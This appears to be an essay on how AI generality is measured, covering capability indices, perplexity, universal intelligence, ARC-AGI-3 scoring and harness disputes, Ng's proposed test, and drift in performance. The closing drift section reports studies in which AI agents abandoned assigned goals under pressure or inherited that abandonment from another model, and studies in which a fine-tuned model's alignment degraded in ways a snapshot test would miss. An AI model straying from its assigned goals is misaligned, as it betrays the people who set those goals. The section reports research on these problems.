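The slope $a_b$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. This is useful when old benchmarks become too easy and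 people stop running them.

A model's scores can depart from its curve because it is specialised. If its overall capability predicts 70% on both a mathematics benchmark and an office-work benchmark, but it scores 85% on mathematics and 55% on office work, it is probably better at mathematics than its overall level suggests. The same scores could also arise because the model saw the mathematics questions in training or had a poor harness for the office work, so a tester would want to see the same pattern on several benchmarks of each kind.

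Calculating the index requires assuming a single dimension of ability, so a rising index isn't evidence that one general ability exists. Two models can have the same score on it but very different strengths and weaknesses.

### Success up to a level of difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo has proposed a way to measure generality that doesn't depend on comparing models. Suppose an exam has ten levels of difficulty, with equal numbers of law and algebra questions at each level. One system answers everything up to level 5 and nothing above it. Another answers all the algebra and none of the law. Both score 50%, but only the first is general, in the sense that it can do everything up to its limit of difficulty.

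To tell them apart, plot each system's success rate $\psi(h)$ against difficulty $h$. The first system's curve stays at 100% and then falls off a cliff at level 5. The second's is flat at 50%. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a formula for generality, $\Gamma$, that they base on Hernández-Orallo's work:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

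Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the system's successes, and $S$ is how widely those successes spread around that average. If difficulty runs continuously from 0 to 10, the first system has a generality of 0.31 and the second 0.15, so the measure ranks them correctly.

But this form of the formula gives misleading results when systems differ in strength. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 comes out eight times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 8, only because its successes cover a shorter range. Both solve everything up to their limits, so they should get the same score. Measuring the range of difficulty over which the success rate falls would fix this, because both systems drop from 100% to zero at a single point. Generality is then separate from strength, and a tester has to report both.

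Deciding what counts as difficult is a harder problem. GPT-5 failed the questions on memory storage, which most adults find easy. If difficulty means difficulty for people, the model fails easy tasks and isn't general. Ranking questions by how difficult they are for models would move these to the top of the scale and make GPT-5 look much more general. The human scale is the obvious choice for a claim about matching humans.

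Hernández-Orallo and others have also worked on demand scales, which replace the single difficulty with several ratings. A tax question might need a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, and a logic puzzle the reverse. A system's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it starts to fail more often than it succeeds. These abilities explain failures better than one average does, and a tester can use them to make predictions about new tasks and then check them. The predictions are only as good as the ratings, which have to include whatever causes the failures. For example, a scale for reasoning won't predict that a model gets worse at law after hours of algebra.

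### Generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues think the search for one underlying ability is a mistake. They separate three assumptions: that systems should do well across many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that a real property called intelligence explains the results (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only the generality assumption.

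Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains robots for all three sports, the second trains them for a fixed list that leaves out polo, and the third looks for a general athletic ability. The first succeeds without assuming that such an ability exists. This shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in an underlying ability, but it doesn't rule one out, since the third engineer fails only because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the three sports make incompatible demands.

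They also find that models often rank differently on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 than they do by people's preferences between chatbots or by results on practical tasks. This can be consistent with the strong general factor, because correlations shrink when the models are close in ability, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

They first define generality as average performance across a population of tasks. They then argue, correctly, that an average can't distinguish systems with different patterns of failure, and switch to the measure based on spread. That argument undermines their first definition.

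They also offer a proof that testing on $n$ tasks with $m$ questions each shrinks the error to about $1/\sqrt{nm}$. An earlier step in the proof includes an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the choice of tasks, but the final line omits it. That error should remain, because asking a million questions in each of ten sampled domains won't reveal much about the domains left out.

I think they are right about the main point, in that a claim of breadth needs no theory of intelligence.

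If one ability produced all the scores, high marks in law and algebra would be a reason to expect high marks in accounting. If we don't assume such an ability, the only general reason to expect success in untested domains is that the tested domains were a fair sample.

### Perplexity as a model's IQ

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a yardstick with no exam questions at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them:

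$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

$N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the log-perplexity, so a log-perplexity of 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

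OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict (or equivalently compress) a huge amount of text. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI repeated the idea in an essay on 30 November, as Free Press Journal reported. The essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations.

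The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.80 for recent models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. At around 0.76, the models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is suggestive, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asks how much of the correlation between perplexity and ability comes from everything improving over time. Release dates cause the same problem for the general factor.

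Perplexity also misses much of what makes models useful. One limit Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*, is that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem step by step before answering, greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. The ten-domain score doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while perplexity barely changed, so perplexity is a poor stand-in for IQ, even if it is useful for tracking the first stage of training.

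Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.8, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average of 1.0. Both totals are 20, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the lower average makes the first look better. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and splitting method, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might need to measure prediction per byte of text instead. A low score also doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate, as Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* point out.

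For a claim about generality, the biggest weakness is that perplexity is an average over whatever text the tester chose. Here is an invented example with equal amounts of code and legal writing:

| Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Code | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| New model | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

The average improves even though the new model is worse than the old one at predicting legal writing. OpenAI's published figures wouldn't even include both columns, because its test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code. A test like that would show only the new model's improvement from 0.90 to 0.70.

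## Can tests on some domains support a claim about all of them?

To generalize from scores in ten domains to the untested ones, a tester needs to know what the untested ones are. People who claim that a system is general rarely specify which domains they mean. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once defined the full set as every task that a computer could generate.

### Every environment a computer can run

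Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, the paper models an agent and an environment that take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, but if the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. Nearly any game, exam or job fits this format with a little effort.

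The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
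- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth.

The weights have to be unequal because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

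The measure does separate breadth from skill. Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess, which is one fairly complex environment, and little anywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks higher.

But nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because finding $K$ means finding the shortest program, and ruling out a shorter candidate may require running it. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. More computing time gives better approximations but doesn't guarantee that any of them is exact. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

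The weights are a bigger problem for verifying a claim of AGI. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the total weight. Which environments are simplest also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. That is negligible for long programs, but ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which is enough to reorder the simple environments that dominate the score. An environment that included contract law would presumably need an enormous program and therefore get almost no weight, so a system could lose all its legal skill without noticeably lowering its universal intelligence score.

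*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I think the objection is right when testing claims of generality. Simplicity may help identify which explanation is true, but it's a poor guide to which tasks matter to people.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that people could run. Drawing some environments at random and stopping each one after a fixed number of turns isn't enough, because a draw weighted by simplicity keeps producing the same trivial environments, and many of those are useless. For example, an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does can't distinguish a highly intelligent agent from one that acts at random.

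Their anytime test replaces $K$ with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. It includes only environments where the agent's actions can still affect its rewards at every point. Testing starts with very simple environments, then adjusts their complexity and the speed of interaction to how well the agent does. An examiner can stop the test at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate score. The score reflects how complex and fast an environment the agent can handle, so the test doesn't have to average over infinitely many environments.

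Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, report results from a simplified prototype of the test. Humans and simple learning programs did the same exercises, each through a suitable interface, and the humans did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype failed to measure intelligence properly, possibly because it didn't adapt to the subject, its patterns were too simple, and it had no social element. This result shows that a test can be fair to every kind of subject and still miss most of what people are good at, though it doesn't refute the full design.

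### What no free lunch does and doesn't rule out

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if all possible problems count equally, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

For example, suppose all 16 sequences of four binary digits are equally likely. A learner sees 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the last digit. Only two sequences start this way, 1111 and 1110, so any prediction is right half the time. The same is true for any other first three digits, so a learner that spots patterns does no better than one that guesses.

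These theorems don't rule out general intelligence, though people sometimes think they do. The theorems apply to humans too, and humans cope with a great many tasks because real tasks aren't drawn evenly from all the logically possible ones and have regularities that a learner can exploit. AGI only has to match people on tasks of that sort.

The theorems rule out a system that is general over all tasks without any assumptions. A claim of generality therefore has to specify a population of tasks and how to weight them. Legg and Hutter specified both, but most people who claim generality do not. The theorems also mean that success on tested tasks is no evidence about untested ones unless something connects the two. Without proof that a single ability produces the scores, that connection has to come from how the tested tasks were sampled.

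### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose an outside body publishes a long list of domains, and a system would fail a share $p$ of them. The body draws $n$ domains at random. The chance that the system passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Domains drawn, all passed | 95% upper bound on the share of failed domains |
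|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A system that fails more than 26% of all domains has less than a 5% chance of passing ten chosen at random. So ten passes are good evidence against a failure rate of 50%, but they can't rule out 25%. Ten or twenty domains may be enough to support a claim about "most" tasks, but a tester needs hundreds to support a claim about practically all of them.

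Allowing some failures weakens the result. The invented claim described earlier required passes in at least 45 of 50 random domains. If a system passes exactly 45, the claim is verified as worded, but the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of about 20% on the share of all domains the system would fail.

The bound also gives every domain equal weight, regardless of how much work depends on it. A system that fails 1% of domains could be useless to most customers if that 1% includes talking on the telephone.

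All of this depends on defining a population and drawing from it at random, and real test batteries do neither. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues and the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues are meant to cover all of cognition rather than sample it, so they need an argument that they are complete. The tasks within each domain are still a sample, though, and graders choose them from whatever benchmarks exist. The tables of results that companies publish at launch are even further from random sampling of a defined population.

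The choice of test domains probably favours AI systems. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, current reasoning models can automate a domain when the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Most benchmarks need the same feedback to mark answers, so the domains that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train for.

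If a computer can check answers in only 40 of 100 domains, a system could pass all 40 but only 20 of the other 60, and so fail 40% overall. A tester who covers only the 40 checkable domains would see no failures. If the tester treats those domains as a random sample, the formula gives an upper bound of 7% on the overall failure rate. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident without correcting the error.

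### When the system has practised for the test

The bound also assumes that the draw is independent of how the developer prepared the system. Contamination breaks this assumption, and so does training towards a benchmark, even when the questions stay secret.

ARC Prize Foundation describes how a model's benchmark score can rise this way even if the private test questions never leak. A developer has a model invent new puzzles in the style of the benchmark, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process until it has covered millions of puzzles. By then the model has seen so many similar puzzles that it hardly needs to adapt to anything new. Its score on that kind of puzzle goes up, but the higher score isn't evidence of how well it would do on other kinds.

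When ARC Prize Foundation verified Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model the benchmark's coloured grids as arrays of digits. The prompt contained neither the benchmark's name nor any mention of colours, but the model's reasoning used green for 3 and magenta for 6, which is the benchmark's own colour code. The foundation concludes that the model's training included plenty of ARC data, and suspects the same of other leading models.

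This is strong evidence that the model knew the format, but it isn't evidence that the model had seen the private questions. It also doesn't show how many points that familiarity added. Public ARC puzzles had been online for years, so the model could have learned the colours from ordinary web text, and the ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that the exposure may have been incidental. Practice on a benchmark's format makes the score less informative about other domains, whether or not the developer intended it.

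One remedy is to draw the domains only after the developer has frozen the model. Another is to test with tasks unlike anything in the training data.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In 2019, François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize, proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. He argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure because developers can achieve it with enough training data, as they did with Go programs.

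If the definition is right, testers could measure how quickly a system learns instead of testing it in every domain. Someone who learns new jobs quickly can reasonably be expected to learn accounting, even if they have never been tested in it. But testers can only observe fast learning on particular kinds of task, so they would still have to show that a system that learns those quickly will also learn other kinds quickly.

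ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consisted of grid puzzles in which the solver had to infer a rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder, so an average puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. The Gemini case suggests why a third version needed more than harder rules.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The first level is easy, so a player can learn the basics without instructions. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only things like objects, symmetry and bouncing.

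The designers used a test reminiscent of Kolmogorov complexity to keep the games different from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It kept 55 semi-private for testing commercial models through their APIs, and another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and were deliberately made different from them.

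A level's score compares the number of actions that the system took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A level's score is the baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, squared, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works. The paper's text caps level scores at 115%, but its formula allows 132%. This matters little, because a game's total can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

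ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system is not penalized for the time or computation it uses between moves. The benchmark therefore measures efficiency in experience, which Chollet cares most about, but not efficiency in computing. In ARC Prize's main run, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempt.

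### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) launched the benchmark on 25 March with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The 100% therefore means that some people could finish each game, not that a typical person could.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one public game, but only two of 14 finished another. Over the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and finished 145, or 42%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* estimated from the same logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human figure, but 48% is plausible given how many attempts ended early.

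The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", because the metric guarantees high human scores and heavily penalizes anything below them. That's too harsh, since ARC Prize states the rule openly, and a claim that AI can learn whatever humans can learn does fail if some people can learn a game that the AI can't. But momom2 is right that the headline can make readers think the average person got full marks. A model that scores 60% may well be doing better than most of the human participants.

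### From 0.50% to 99.9%

ARC Prize soon changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median one. Under the new baseline, the best model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. Chollet said after the launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported.

The improvement came within six months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its reasoning.

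OpenAI had explained in July why the harness matters so much. The official setup at the time discarded all the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could still see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the setup also cut the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

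Astra's results show the same pattern. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On these games, keeping earlier work helped much more than extra reasoning.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which figure describes the model. ARC Prize defends 62.7% because it argues that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information it needs, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI defends the higher figure by arguing that nobody uses the model that way. Its products retain reasoning, much as a human player remembers the plan from one move to the next, and The Next Web notes that any developer can turn on the same features.

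I find OpenAI's argument convincing for a claim about the system that customers use, and ARC Prize's convincing for comparisons between companies. The 62.7% is also the safer figure for claiming that the model is general whatever software surrounds it. The 37-point gap shows how much of the performance depends on one support, and testers can find such dependences by deliberately removing supports.

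The 99.9% would be much less impressive if the harness had contained advice about the games. The Provider Adapter instead manages memory in the same way for any long task, but some harnesses do contain such advice. ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. On a version of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The researchers' design helped with one game but not the other, so the high score showed little about the model's generality. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system with a self-reported 100% on the public games, but ARC Prize warns against reading such scores as progress towards AGI.

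### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove that a system is AGI.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, so one kind of game that people learn and a machine doesn't is enough to refute the claim for that machine. If the machine later learns the game, that counterexample disappears, but others may remain. This can look like moving the goalposts, because ARC Prize published its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," and a model has since closed the gap. But the definition requires more than closing that one gap.

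Astra's score of 99.9% over 55 games means it finished all of them, because failing even the last level of a ten-level game would have lowered the score by about 0.3 points. If those games were a random draw from the ones ARC Prize's studio might make under the same rules, the sampling bound implies that Astra would probably fail at most about 5% of such games. That's a strong result about small, deterministic games with fixed goals, but it doesn't support claims about domains outside that population, such as contract law.

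It's also uncertain which ability the games test. ARC Prize designed them to be hard for reasoning and easy for perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs the results. ARC Prize Foundation would reply that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a game whose frames reached it in the same format both times. But the Duke harness let the model run code on its record of the game, which might have helped it read the grids as well as plan. If perception was the main obstacle, part of the jump from 0.50% comes from reading grids better.

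Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, but at Astra's launch the two models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Within that tie, Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents, but it hallucinated less and did better on long pieces of knowledge work. If fast learning in unfamiliar games were a reliable sign of ability everywhere, a gain this large should have raised the index score too. This is only one pair of models, but the evidence so far is against using ARC-AGI-3 scores to infer ability in other domains.

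### Letting a judge set the work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, proposes testing without a fixed test set. He objects that developers tune their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence.

In his Turing-AGI Test, an AI system or a skilled professional works at a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

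The secrecy largely prevents training towards the test, since a developer can't train a system for a job that the judge hasn't designed yet. The training period also requires the system to learn, as Chollet would want, but in realistic work instead of a game. Unlike ARC-AGI-3's population of tasks, Ng's covers anything a remote worker might do, which is close to what the public means by AGI.

The weakness is that one judge who sets one job samples only one domain. In the table above, a single pass is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 jobs without a failure. At three days each, the jobs would take 177 days, and a skilled human would also have to do every one to provide the comparison.

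Judges also don't choose domains at random. A friendly judge may pick office tasks that models already do well. A hostile judge who knows the model's weak points will test those, and a pass is then stronger evidence than the formula suggests, although nobody can say how much stronger. An organiser could fix this by drawing occupations at random from an official list and having a different practitioner design the tasks for each one. Judges would still control the details, which keeps the tasks fresh, but not which domains the system faces.

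## How does drift differ from a lack of generality?

The tests described so far measure how many domains a system can handle. They aren't designed to detect drift, which usually requires a different fix than a missing ability does.

A system that lacks generality scores low in some domain in every condition. Drift is a departure from the system's own baseline, which can be its score at an earlier time or in a fresh session. A tester can find a lack of generality by comparing the system with a pass mark or with people, but finding drift requires at least two scores from the same system.

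Write $s(b)$ for a system's score in domain $b$ in a fresh session, and $s(b \mid a)$ for its score in $b$ after work in domain $a$ in the same session. The transition effect is

$$s(b \mid a) - s(b)$$

A system that scores 85 on law tasks when fresh and 60 after working on mathematics has a transition effect of −25 points. The effect can also be positive, since drafting a contract might help with a tax question about the same deal. It also depends on the order of the domains, so working on mathematics first may lower the law score even if the reverse order doesn't lower the mathematics score.

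Small effects are hard to tell from noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore first compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any gap shows how much apparent drift noise can produce. With 100 questions in each condition, a fall from 85 to 60 would be very unlikely to come from noise, but a fall from 85 to 80 easily could.

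### Three systems that score 60

Suppose three invented systems, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each spend several hours on mathematics and then take a law test with a pass mark of 70. All three score 60. Their other law scores differ:

| System | Fresh, last month | Fresh, now | After mathematics, now | Transition effect now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Birch | 85 | 85 | 60 | −25 |
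| Cedar (updated since last month) | 85 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Alder lacks generality in law, and doing mathematics first made no difference. Birch passes comfortably when fresh but loses 25 points after doing mathematics, which is drift within a session. Cedar passed last month but has drifted since its developer updated it, so it now lacks generality in law too.

Birch would pass a snapshot test of law in a fresh session today, so the test would miss its drop after mathematics. Alder and Cedar would both score 60, which wouldn't show that Cedar used to be better. Last month's snapshot test would still show Cedar at 85. All three systems would fail a law test given after mathematics, but the result wouldn't show why, and the remedy depends on the reason. Alder needs more legal training, Birch may only need a new session, and Cedar's users could go back to the old version if the developer still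 offers it.

Alder's transition effect of zero doesn't show that it is competent. A system that scores 0 in law can't score any lower, so a very weak system can look perfectly stable. A transition effect therefore means little unless the tester also reports the fresh score.

### What can change

A score can move for at least five reasons, and a new session fixes only one of them.

| What changes | Example for a law test | Does a fresh session restore the score? |
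|---|---|---|
| The content of the session | Hours of mathematics come before the law questions | Yes |
| The model's weights | The owner trains the model on medical records, and its law score falls | No |
| The version served under the same name | The provider replaces the model without telling users | No |
| The world the questions describe | A court changes a filing deadline, and the model still gives the old one | No |
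| The test | The examiners adopt a stricter marking guide | No |

When a model's version changes, its weights often change too. The person who trains the model knows about the change, but a customer may not. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same experiment, run through the same GPT-4o endpoint in May and June 2026, gave opposite results, and attributes the difference to an unannounced update.

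When the world changes, a model may give the same answers as before and still perform worse, because those answers are now wrong. A change to the test moves the score without affecting performance. For instance, ARC Prize's switch to a median human baseline changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3 without changing any model.

Statisticians have their own terms for some of these changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines concept drift as a change over time in the joint probability of the inputs $X$ and the correct answers $y$. This probability has two parts:

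$$P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) \times P_t(y \mid X)$$

$P_t(X)$ describes which questions come up at time $t$, and $P_t(y \mid X)$ describes which answers are correct for them. If only the mix of questions changes, statisticians call it virtual drift or covariate shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses customer demographics to make predictions, and then its customer base changes. If the correct answers change, as with the filing deadline, statisticians call it real drift. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, usually means that a system's test data differ from its training data, although some writers use the terms interchangeably.

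All of these terms describe data, whereas a transition effect describes a system's performance. Birch's score falls even if its law questions come from the same pool both times, so neither kind of concept drift explains the fall. If the whole session counts as the input, one could still call this a distribution shift, because hours of mathematics followed by a contract is probably a rare sequence in training data. Alder may have had too little law in its training, which would be a simpler distribution shift.

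### Changes in goals, persona and style

Researchers also use "drift" for changes in what a system aims at or how it behaves, which can happen without any loss of ability.

Goal drift is a tendency to stray from an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had AI agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimizing carbon emissions, then showed them emails and news that favoured profit. They measured drift as the share of the budget that an agent put into stocks that suited its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the run with the emails and news. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

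All four models in that study drifted to some degree. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, up to 2025's GPT-5.1, and found that only the older GPT-4o mini strayed noticeably from its goal over 30 steps of pressure. But several of the newer models also strayed when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already abandoned the goal.

An agent that buys oil shares against its instructions may still choose them expertly, so goal drift isn't evidence that it has lost its trading skill. But drift and a lack of ability can be hard to tell apart. When the goal switched partway through a run, most of Menon and colleagues' models identified the new goal. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. The drift score is the same whether the old goal still influenced them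 or they failed to work out what the new one required.

In persona drift, a model moves away from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures this from activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The researchers recorded activations in three open models acting as a normal assistant and then playing hundreds of roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. Subtracting the average role-playing activations from the average assistant activations gives a direction, and a model's position along that direction shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

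In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed in the assistant range for coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. A change of domain can therefore change a model's persona, whether or not it changes the model's ability. The latest user message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn, so returning to coding would probably restore the assistant persona.

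Lu and colleagues also held two of the models near their usual position, which cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance across four benchmarks, including one for mathematics. This is decent evidence that persona and ability can change separately, but finding out whether a model deep in a therapy conversation can still do mathematics would require a mathematics test at that point.

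Kaplan studies disposition drift, a change in tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, and measures it as the change in the share of answers that count as aligned. After training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, one small model looked no different from a copy trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A snapshot test in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this decline. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven tendencies didn't change even though two of them clearly did. Averages cause the same problem in capability profiles.

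Style is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative about ability. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) used entropy to measure how varied an agent's opening words were. With 280,000 tokens of filler in the session, entropy fell by 54% on one question, while Tanner's own rating of the answers stayed at 5 out of 5. The filler was a single bureaucratic text repeated many times, and in a related experiment the drift disappeared when Tanner used varied text, so the change in style may not reflect ordinary long sessions.

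Some measures mix style and ability. The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 quantities, including variation in answer length and how often humans have to step in. The index could fall because the agent is failing, or partly because its answers vary more in length. The 42% drop in task success that Rath reports comes from a simulation, so it isn't evidence about real agents.

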